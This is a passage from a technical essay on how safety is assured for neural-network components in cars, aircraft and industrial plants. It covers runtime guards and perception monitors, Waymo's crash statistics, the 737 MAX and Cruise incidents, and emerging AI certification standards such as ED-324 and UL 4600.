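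Emergency braking with conventional radar avoids this dependence but protects against only some accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that needed 37 categories to classify 5.9 million accidents, and American Automobile Association tests in which current braking systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. Sudden braking can also cause a rear-end collision. But a car has only a few possible responses in the last second before a crash, mainly braking and swerving, so a set of simple guards might not need to recognise every kind of accident.

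However reliable a guard is, the guarantee is limited by its coverage, the share of dangerous situations it can handle. Suppose a car's main system creates a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours, and an emergency brake that never fails can handle 90 percent of these situations. The remaining 10 percent still occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. To reach 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the rate for a car ten times safer than a human driver, the brake would have to handle 99.97 percent.

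### Attempts to reduce the need for trusted perception

One option is to narrow the operational design domain until a simple guard is enough. For example, an autonomous shuttle on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise cyclists. Where this is impractical, Bloomfield and Rushby propose in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) several emergency guards, each for a small set of conditions such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". A selector would activate the guard that suits the current conditions. This should reduce false alarms, but the selector must recognise the conditions correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the selector to need machine learning too, though for a much easier task than full perception.

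An intermediate safety system with different sensors from the main system can reduce how often a car needs its emergency brake. Suppose the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The intermediate system, which uses a simpler local model, might register only an unidentified obstacle and change lanes early, so that the emergency brake doesn't have to stop the car abruptly. Because the two learned systems may share errors, engineers cannot simply multiply their miss rates. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require the intermediate system only to make emergency braking tolerably rare. Nuclear plants similarly have a limitation system that acts before the shutdown system has to.

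Some outputs are easy to check even when producing them takes AI. A conventional program can verify a proof or test a planned path against the physics of braking. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends such checks from immediate collisions to whether, after a command, the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. These methods work for plans and actions, but there is no similar check for the statement "there is no pedestrian ahead", because the checker would need its own knowledge of the road.

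A monitor can still check the perception system's output for inconsistencies. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested one on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required the network to keep its confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of images while a pedestrian was within 30 metres ahead. In 100 difficult runs, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times without internal warning. The monitor caught 29 of those 31 failures. In one of them, low sun made the network stop detecting a pedestrian for 12 images in a row, and the monitor detected that a tracked person had vanished without leaving the area.

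Catching 93.5 percent of failures would cut undetected failures about fifteenfold, a little more than one SIL band. With only 31 failures, though, the true miss rate could be as high as 19 percent at 95 percent confidence, which would cut them only about fivefold. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, from which Yang and Wang calculate an upper limit of 3.6 percent on the false-alarm rate. At that limit, a car that met 50 such scenes a day would react to a false alarm about twice a day.

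The two missed failures are more worrying than the percentage. In both, the network labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence, so its output looked consistent. Yang and Wang propose a rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can apply this rule because it has the true label of each object, but a monitor in a real car has no access to true labels.

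Other monitors examine the input and reject images unlike those in the training data. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, include such filters in a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. Each of three cameras feeds its own filter and neural network, which estimates the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line. In flight simulator data, a network trained only on morning images had an average squared error 45 times as large at night, which shows why a filter is needed. Training on all conditions helped a great deal, but the night error was still four to six times the daytime error.

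Paul and colleagues rate both misleading steering data from the combined system and total loss of that data as catastrophic. A strict filter that blocks misleading data could therefore cause an equally serious loss of data, particularly at night, when all three cameras face the same darkness. Engineers would have to measure how often the filter accepts bad images and how often it rejects good ones. Yang and Wang add that such detectors depend on the particular model and dataset. A detection rate measured with fog, for example, is weak evidence of how well the filter would detect a scratched lens.

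### Dependability and trustworthiness

Bloomfield and Rushby call minimising trust in AI components the dependability perspective. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers seek assurance for the AI itself through careful training, analysis, testing and internal restrictions. Real systems can fall anywhere between the two, depending on how much credit assessors give the AI.

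In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue for dependability, which they describe as choosing "safe use of AI" over "safe AI". Harm depends on what a system does and where it operates, so engineers can derive a required failure rate only for the whole system in its setting. Engineers already know how to design and assure conventional guards, and have long used similar methods to contain bought-in software whose quality they could not establish. A guard's guarantee can also remain valid after developers retrain the network.

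The best argument for making the network itself trustworthy comes from perception. If conventional sensors cannot tell whether the road is clear and the guard uses learned perception instead, the guarantee again depends on a network, which must then be improved directly. Improving the guarded network also helps where a good guard exists. In Littlewood and Rushby's bound, halving the network's failure probability halves the product term, though not the allowance for common causes. Where losing the function is itself catastrophic, as on the runway, switching off a doubtful network is safe only if something else can take over.

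Bloomfield and Rushby reply that current work on trustworthy perception is good practice but is not assurance. This seems right for cars on open roads, because nobody has shown a miss rate anywhere near the targets. But their own alternative has not been shown to provide the necessary coverage either. Which approach is stronger can depend on location, even for the same machine. At an airport with a radio landing beam, a conventional receiver could check the runway networks' estimate of the centre line, but on an unequipped runway the cameras might be the only source of that information.

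## Records of systems in service

Proofs, tests and guards support predictions about a system before it enters service. Once it is in use, people can count its failures. Airliners have the longest record of this kind among systems with very low target failure rates. Driverless taxis, which are built around neural networks, now have a substantial record too.

### Airliner software

Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no modern aircraft accident has come from a verification failure. This claim does not cover accidents in which the software correctly implemented a wrong specification, because verification only compares the finished system with its specification and safety requirements.

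Bloomfield and Rushby have worked on software assurance for decades, but they offer the claim as a summary of experience, without a count of accidents or a rule for classifying them. Some failures fit either category. The first Ariane 5 rocket, for example, reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The new rocket picked up sideways speed faster, a number grew too large for the space the program gave it, and both guidance computers shut down. A reviewer could call this a coding mistake, because the program did not check the size of the number, or a requirements mistake, because nobody had updated the expected flight path. Bloomfield and Rushby list it among "system failures", which mostly involve components that meet their requirements.

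Hindsight also makes it easy to blame the requirements, because an investigator who knows how an accident happened can nearly always name a requirement that would have prevented it. The claim still has some content, because if a coding error had broken a clear requirement and brought down an airliner, it would have been hard to reclassify as a requirements error.

Even a perfect service record supports only a limited claim about the failure rate. If an aircraft type's software caused no catastrophe in a whole service life of 150 million to 1.5 billion hours, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the rate of catastrophes between 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. That is good evidence about the type as a whole, but it is not complete until the last aircraft retires.

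### The 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what the classification leaves out. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. When a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the tailplane to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

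The software met its requirements, but the hazard analysis was wrong. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as Major because it assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. Had Boeing rated it Catastrophic, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would have prohibited a design that depended on one sensor. A fault tree would have shown the sensor as a cut set by itself.

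Engineers can have the right parts list, the right failure rates and correct code, and still reach a wrong answer because of one assumption about people. More tests of the MCAS code against its requirements would only have confirmed that it behaved as intended. The Boeing 737 MAX had made fewer than a million flights by the second crash, so its accident rate was around one per million flight hours, roughly 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

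Aviation's good record therefore owes something to repair as well as design. Airlines and manufacturers must report incidents promptly, and the FAA can order corrections or ground a fleet, as it did with the MAX from 2019 to 2020. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and fixing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. Continuing to fly can still be dangerous. The MAX fleet kept flying after its first crash, and the second came less than five months later.

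Engineers could identify what was wrong with MCAS. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading, and reviewers could check those changes in the code. After a neural network fails, developers can add examples and retrain it, but they cannot point to the requirement they corrected or easily show that the rest of its behavior stayed the same.

### The 2016 mileage estimate

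The best-known estimate of how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They concluded that it would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that, at the low end, autonomous vehicles would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure follows from the 3/n rule. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The most any developer had logged at the time was about 1.3 million miles, according to Fortune (2016).

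Showing a modest improvement takes far longer, because testers have to distinguish two similar rates. RAND estimated that showing a 20 percent improvement would take 5 billion miles of driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this estimate, like similar ones from Volvo and Mobileye, used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection affects the exact numbers more than Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before cars went on sale.

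The estimated mileage needed was much lower for more common events, such as injuries. Fortune gives 2.29 million road injuries for 3 trillion miles of driving, so by the same rule about 4 million miles without an injury would have been enough to show that a system matched human drivers' injury rate.

### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone behind the wheel by the end of June 2026. That almost equals the 2016 figure for deaths, although Waymo built up this distance by carrying passengers, not in tests before release. Waymo compares its crashes with those human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance:

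| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are based on the assumptions that the number of crashes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, and that the human figure is exact.

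The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties, on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. It includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and the cities in the data have little snow.

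A crash counts if something touched the Waymo vehicle and someone was injured, whether in any vehicle or on foot, regardless of who caused it. One report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026) describes a speeding SUV that hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Counting crashes this way does not bias the comparison, because the human figures also include crashes regardless of fault, but the crash rate is not the rate at which Waymo's software fails.

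Humans leave about a third of injury crashes unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate for injuries of any kind. It does not adjust the rate for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers. The gap also seems unlikely to come from Waymo's cars sometimes travelling with nobody inside to be hurt, because crashes in which an airbag deployed were 82 percent less frequent too, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The greater safety of newer cars seems to explain little of the gap either. An insurance study of 25 million miles found 90 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for recent human-driven models, and 92 percent fewer than for all human-driven cars.

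Much of this analysis comes from Waymo itself. A peer-reviewed version by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

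The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, independently checked Waymo's safety record. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The institute's researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This rate is 68 percent lower, with an interval of roughly 60 to 76 percent. The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own figures.

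The results for single cities agree less well. IIHS found a reduction of only 35 percent in San Francisco and 76 percent in Phoenix, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 71 percent fewer in Phoenix. The two sets of figures cover different kinds of crash and use different human rates for comparison, so both can be right. The choice of comparison matters, because in Waymo's figures the human injury rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while the rate for its own cars is nearly the same in both.

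### Which rates the mileage can bound

A comparison with human drivers can be convincing while the absolute rate remains far above an aviation target. At 30 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 9 million hours. The same crash counts give these upper limits, at 95 percent confidence:

| Outcome | Per million miles | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.76 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Serious injury or death | 0.029 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
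| Death, if no crash was fatal | 0.011 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Death, if all three serious crashes were fatal | 0.029 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Aviation limit for one catastrophic condition | | 10⁻⁹ |

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. The serious category includes fatal crashes, so the true limit should lie between the two rows for deaths. The limit could be somewhat higher, because Waymo leaves a crash out of that category if it cannot get the police report in time.

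With no fatal crashes, the limit would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national average that Kalra and Paddock used. The mileage is therefore still too low to show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers, although the results for serious injuries make it likely. Waymo also cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This result is encouraging, but the study covers only the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers have, and driverless cars may have other kinds.

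The best limit for deaths is about 330 times the aviation figure. Part of that gap arises because the limit counts every fatal crash, including those other drivers cause, while the aviation figure covers a single failure condition. The limit is still three to nine times the 10⁻⁷ per hour that aviation's founders allowed for all of an aircraft's systems together.

More driving will close the gap slowly. Quartz (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles in March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million every three months. At that pace, it would need some 12 more years without a death to support a death rate one-tenth that of human drivers, and about 450 years to support 10⁻⁹ per hour. A larger fleet would accumulate the miles sooner but expose more people to risk in the meantime.

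### What weakens the prediction

These limits describe what has already happened. They apply to the future only if the cars and their surroundings stay much the same, and Waymo keeps changing both.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, data or tools change. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. If a company replaced its software every three months, and each version drove 50 million miles without a death, the upper limit on any one version's death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human average. Pooling is reasonable if each release resembles the last and the company tests it well, but the mileage doesn't show whether either condition holds.

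New places and vehicles raise a similar problem. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to go driverless in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and was testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. It also plans services in London, Munich and Singapore. Its data from the five cities include almost no driving in snow, which Denver gets every winter, and no driving on the left, which London and Singapore require.

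Waymo's crash rate also depends on its remote staff and the mobile network, as well as the cars. When a vehicle encounters a confusing scene, it can request information from a remote employee, which the company describes as part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. If a company halved the number of staff per car, or the network failed across a city, past mileage would be a poor guide to future crash rates.

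The published crash rates also depend partly on which companies choose to release their mileage. American rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. IIHS also had crash reports from Cruise, Zoox and others, but could not calculate a rate for any of them without mileage. A company with a bad rate has little reason to publish its mileage, so Waymo's results cannot be taken to represent driverless cars in general.

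The confidence intervals also assume that crash counts follow a Poisson distribution, which may not hold. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which test cars in California left autonomous mode between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as a Poisson distribution predicts, and after allowing for this extra variation, they could no longer distinguish an apparent improvement over time from chance. If injury crashes varied as much, the interval for Waymo's 82 percent reduction would widen only slightly, to about 78 to 85 percent. The doubts about changing software and new cities are more serious, because widening the interval does not account for them.

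### The Cruise collision and the construction zones

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, for which the planned response was to pull over, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet as it did so.

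Another driver largely caused the first impact, and a human driving the taxi might have hit her too. The dragging was a separate failure. It resembles the 737 MAX in that a perception error combined with a response that was safe only if the perception was right. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but it is dangerous after the rare one that leaves a person under the car. A simple guard could have kept the car still after any impact, though it would sometimes leave the car stopped in moving traffic.

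Cruise lost its permission to operate in the city. Bloomfield and Rushby see the reaction as a sign that the public has little tolerance for such accidents, though they think Cruise's poor initial response probably contributed. Cruise later admitted that it had left the dragging out of a crash report it sent to federal regulators. The accuracy of a failure rate based on such reports therefore depends on the company describing its failures honestly.

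Waymo's average has also hidden a specific hazard. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). This is typical of a systematic fault, which every car with the same software shares. Such incidents appear in the injury figures only if somebody gets hurt.

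### Safer on average

A traditional guarantee sets a limit for each hazard, whereas "safer than human drivers on average" is a claim about all crashes combined. The total can be low even if one hazard exceeds its limit. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove, and Waymo had about three. If a fault in construction zones had created a new danger to road workers and caused ten more serious crashes, Waymo would still have had 78 percent fewer than human drivers.

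Waymo uses the crash comparison to check its methods after deployment. It decides whether a new release is safe enough through a separate safety case, which groups the possible hazards and sets acceptance criteria before deployment.

There is still a good case for accepting the average. The cars replace human drivers, who offer no guarantee against any hazard and are involved in crashes that kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. It also cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. A measured total also includes the effects of hazards that nobody thought of. A hazard analysis leaves those out and can also be wrong, as Boeing's analysis of MCAS was.

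The case is strongest for a service that already has the record and runs similar software in the same cities. It is much weaker for a company's first driverless cars, because their passengers and people nearby bear the risk before any average exists, and may not be the people who benefit later. Developers of those cars still need evidence about each hazard.

The argument does not apply to airliners either. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have nearly four injury crashes per million miles, so a few million miles can reveal a large improvement. An AI flight control system would replace equipment that already fails extremely rarely. Even showing that it was no worse than 10⁻⁷ catastrophes per hour would take 30 million hours without a catastrophe, and passengers would have to be aboard for most of them.

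## What evidence the new standards for AI accept

Regulators have to decide what evidence they will accept for an AI flight control system before it carries passengers. Committees of engineers and officials are now writing standards for such evidence in aviation, industry and cars. Because committee members have to agree on the wording, the standards are a fair guide to what specialists think developers can currently demonstrate. In aviation, they have so far agreed only on networks that stop learning before they enter service and whose failure would be classified as no worse than Major (DAL C).

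### The aviation documents

The main aviation standard will be ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983. It comes from the joint committee that wrote the 2021 statement of concerns about machine learning. Pai (2023) explained in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* that the committee hopes regulators will accept compliance with the standard as a way of meeting their own rules, as they do with DO-178C.

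SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The draft covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a network on examples with known answers. Developers still begin with a hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is DAL A or B. The committee says it set this limit to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

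The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its publication target of June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The page does not mention the DAL C limit, so the final text could differ. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that in 2025 the members had not agreed on guidance for DAL A or B.

The limit is also close to the point where direct testing becomes impractical. Running day and night, 1,000 simulated copies would need less than two weeks without a failure to demonstrate DAL C's rate of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, but about three and a half years to demonstrate DAL B's 10⁻⁷. Developers with a realistic simulator can therefore support a DAL C claim with measurements, but at higher levels they would have to rely mainly on evidence of how they developed the network.

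The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has two documents in progress. One is NPA 2025-07, its first proposed AI rules, written in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to the public comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The other document is a non-binding concept paper that sets out EASA's thinking. EASA (2026) released the paper's proposed third issue for comment in June.

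Both documents grade AI by how much people hand over to it, separately from the DAL. In EASA (2026), Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. Although guidance exists for Level 3, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals above Level 1 before 2035, and none before 2050 for systems that people cannot override.

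The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. Developers can assess each version of a fixed network before releasing it, but they can't do this for a network that keeps changing, so the FAA treats learning AI as a research topic. The FAA sets no single limit on how critical an AI system's function can be, but it wants to start where failures do the least harm. On a small drone, for example, DAL D may be enough even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control.

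| Document | Status | AI it covers | Highest criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning, fixed before use | DAL C in the 2025 draft |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026, responses pending in September | Supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Limited at first |
| EASA's concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | DAL C at first, under the 2024 issue |
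| FAA roadmap | Version I, 2024 | Fixed networks first | No fixed limit, low-risk functions first |

Regulators also disagree about how much of the existing law they need to change. The FAA thinks its current regulations will be adequate for fixed networks, because they require equipment to do its job and keep failures acceptable, whatever the technology. It considers the more detailed guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, a special condition from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, finds gaps in the certification specifications for small aeroplanes themselves.

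### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA addresses the loss of traceability with "learning assurance". This means taking planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process until there is enough confidence that the network meets its requirements and works on new inputs. In an early paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA said assurance should shift to the data and the learning process.

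Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and verification up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V, making a W. In the ED-324 version, the first V produces and checks a trained model, and the second implements it in software and hardware on the aircraft.

The compressor's network can illustrate the steps, although aviation rules would not apply to it. The developers first declare its operational design domain, meaning the pressures, temperatures, gas moisture and sensor conditions it must work in. They then set measurable requirements, such as missing no more than one dangerous surge in 1,000 overall and one in 500 with wet gas.

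Next the developers collect data from the whole domain, check the labels, and keep separate sets for training, tuning and final testing. A test set that matches real use may contain too few hard cases. If 5 percent of surges involve wet gas, a test set of 1,000 surges has only about 50 wet ones. Even with no misses among those 50, the true miss rate for wet surges could be as high as 6 percent. To support the requirement of one in 500, they would need 1,500 wet surges without a miss.

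Developers train the network offline and record the data, settings and software they used, so that auditors can trace how each version was made. They then test it on data they set aside, as well as on noisy and abnormal inputs. EASA also asks for a quantified bound on how well the network generalises. For deep networks, bounds calculated from the training data alone are far too loose, so in practice the figure has to come mainly from separate test data.

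Finally, the developers convert the trained model to run on the aircraft's computer. They must show that the conversion has not made the model's behaviour worse, for instance through different rounding. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to check this in the complete system, because checking the software and hardware separately cannot show that together they reproduce the trained model. If the processor is later changed, engineers must reassess which evidence still holds.

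These steps replace some of what traceability provided:

| What reviewers check in ordinary code | What replaces it for a learned component |
|---|---|
| Each line serves a requirement | The network is operating inside its declared domain |
| Tests derived from the requirements cover the code | Independent test data covers the domain |
| The history of each version is known | Records link the model to its data and training |
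| The installed program matches the design | Ordinary tracing from the trained model to the code, plus a comparison of outputs |

The last two replacements are about as good as the originals. The first, the declared domain, is much weaker, although *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that EASA calls it a "proxy" for traceability. Wet gas is inside the compressor network's domain, but the network can still miss surges there. Checking that an input is in the domain shows that the developers meant the network to handle it, but not that the network handles it correctly. Nothing in the table replaces a reviewer's search for code that serves no requirement, so designers have to contain unwanted behaviour elsewhere in the system.

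For practical purposes, the ED-324 committee treats only hardware failures as random and a network's errors as systematic. The deployed model counts as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But the committee also equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. A network that misses one surge in 1,000 could therefore count as correct if its requirement allows that many misses.

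### Judging the process or the finished network

The FAA objects that the draft of ED-324 puts too much emphasis on how developers build a network and too little on the network itself. The agency has long accepted process evidence for conventional software, but it has good reason to treat learning assurance differently. Learning assurance has no record comparable to the decades of safe flight with software developed under DO-178C and its predecessors, though nobody has proved that those standards caused the safety.

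Bezzecchi and colleagues list what the FAA wants applicants to specify and demonstrate for the deployed network:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much a small change in the input alters the output
- how completely the data covers the valid inputs

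This is closer to a reliability guarantee than a record of good practice is, but the FAA still needs data that represents real operation. The FAA also says in its roadmap that engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour for a failure modes and effects analysis, and suggests extensive stress testing instead. Stress tests can reveal unanticipated failure modes, but testers cannot calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how often the stressful conditions occur.

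Collins Aerospace has taken one network through the FAA's process. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots and replaced an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins chose a DAL D function, where the pilots make the decision. It submitted a description of the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in an approved paper on how this evidence could show compliance. The work took more than a year, and the network got no concessions for being only a small part of a larger system.

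The case shows that developers can bring a neural network within the existing rules. But it was an easy case, because the older algorithm could presumably supply the right answer for any test input, while no such reference exists for a network that detects obstacles in camera images.

For harder cases, developers have objectives but few approved methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA has issued no guidelines on which tools and methods to use. Two competent teams could therefore meet the same objective with evidence of very different strength, and assessors would have no agreed way to compare that evidence.

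### Industry and cars

In industry, assessors still have to work from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which advises against AI at SIL 2 and above. The third edition of its software part is still a draft.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives advice but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can assess the first class with existing safety standards. For the second, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the AI needs and methods for achieving them. For the third, engineers cannot identify such properties and methods. The report also separates uses by how directly the AI affects safety. A network that shuts down the compressor would be part of the safety function. One that only sets the motor speed would be outside it, but could affect safety indirectly by causing more overpressures. ISO and IEC have been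 developing a successor, TS 22440, to turn this advice into requirements.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) compares the standards and specifications that car makers can use. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but cannot recognise an unusual vehicle. Under this standard, developers test the system in the dangerous situations they know about and search for others until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most detailed guidance on machine learning, and recommends measures such as redundancy and robustness testing. UL 4600 requires developers to justify their safety claims in an assurance case.

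| Document | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, 2024 | Properties such as robustness, and methods for achieving them |
| ISO 21448 | Standard, 2022 | Tests of known hazards and a search for unknown ones |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification, 2024 | Data, testing and safeguards over the AI's whole life |
| UL 4600 | American standard, first published in 2020 | A complete assurance case |

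None of these four sets a limit on criticality like the one in the ED-324 draft. A newer document, SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026), describes methods for checking AI but contains no mandatory requirements.

Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that none of the documents fully covers the weaknesses of neural networks. They applied the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 to a network that interprets camera images for a self-driving car. They easily identified hazards, such as a collision after the network fails to detect an object in unfamiliar conditions. But the resulting safety goal was to ensure reliable detection in "diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios". Nobody knows how to verify that, so the analysis doesn't give engineers a requirement they can test.

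The same analysis shows why a limit on criticality would not work for driverless cars. An ASIL is lower if a driver can prevent the harm, but a driverless car has nobody to take over. The strictest requirements therefore apply to the network where developers most need it. Aircraft makers can keep networks out of critical functions because conventional equipment already performs them, but makers of driverless cars have no conventional way to recognise pedestrians reliably.

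### Three ways to deal with missing evidence

The committees have responded to this lack of evidence in three ways. First, the ED-324 draft limits how severe the consequences of an AI component's failure may be. It would admit a network that warns pilots about a "No Entry" sign, since missing a sign is classed as Minor, but exclude the runway alignment system described by Paul and colleagues, whose failure could be catastrophic. This limits the harm from an undetected fault, as long as the hazard analysis is right. That analysis can be wrong. For example, Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as Major, the most severe class the draft allows.

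EASA's proposed third issue could relax the limit for AI that makes flying safer overall. Certifiers have traditionally assessed what happens when equipment fails and given no credit for the accidents it prevents. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA proposes to lower the required assurance level by one step where developers can demonstrate a net benefit, though never for the most catastrophic failures. If the limit applied to the reduced level, some functions now rated DAL B could qualify as DAL C.

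This resembles the argument for accepting driverless cars that are safer on average. In both cases, a good average can hide a specific hazard. EASA would also let developers gather data in "shadow operations". This could build a service record without exposing passengers to the network's mistakes, but it would not show how pilots respond once they start relying on the network.

A second response is to give the safety function to a conventional mechanism. A plant owner who follows the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 at SIL 2 or above takes this approach, using a neural network to optimise the compressor and a pressure switch to protect the vessel. TR 5469 also describes supervision functions that keep an AI system within safe limits. Of the three responses, this one gives the strongest guarantee, but the mechanism must be able to detect the danger without AI.

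The third response, in UL 4600, is to accept any technology if the developers can argue convincingly that it is safe. This suits driverless cars, and it makes developers explain how each piece of evidence supports their claim. But the standard does not specify what failure rate is low enough or how much evidence a given rate needs, so a well-organised argument can still depend on a miss rate that nobody has measured.

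Developers can combine these approaches, for example by using an assurance case to explain why a guard is sufficient. But none of them supplies the missing evidence for a network at DAL A with no adequate guard. The first rules out the application, the second does not apply, and the third leaves the decision to an assessor.

### Objections from pilots and engineers

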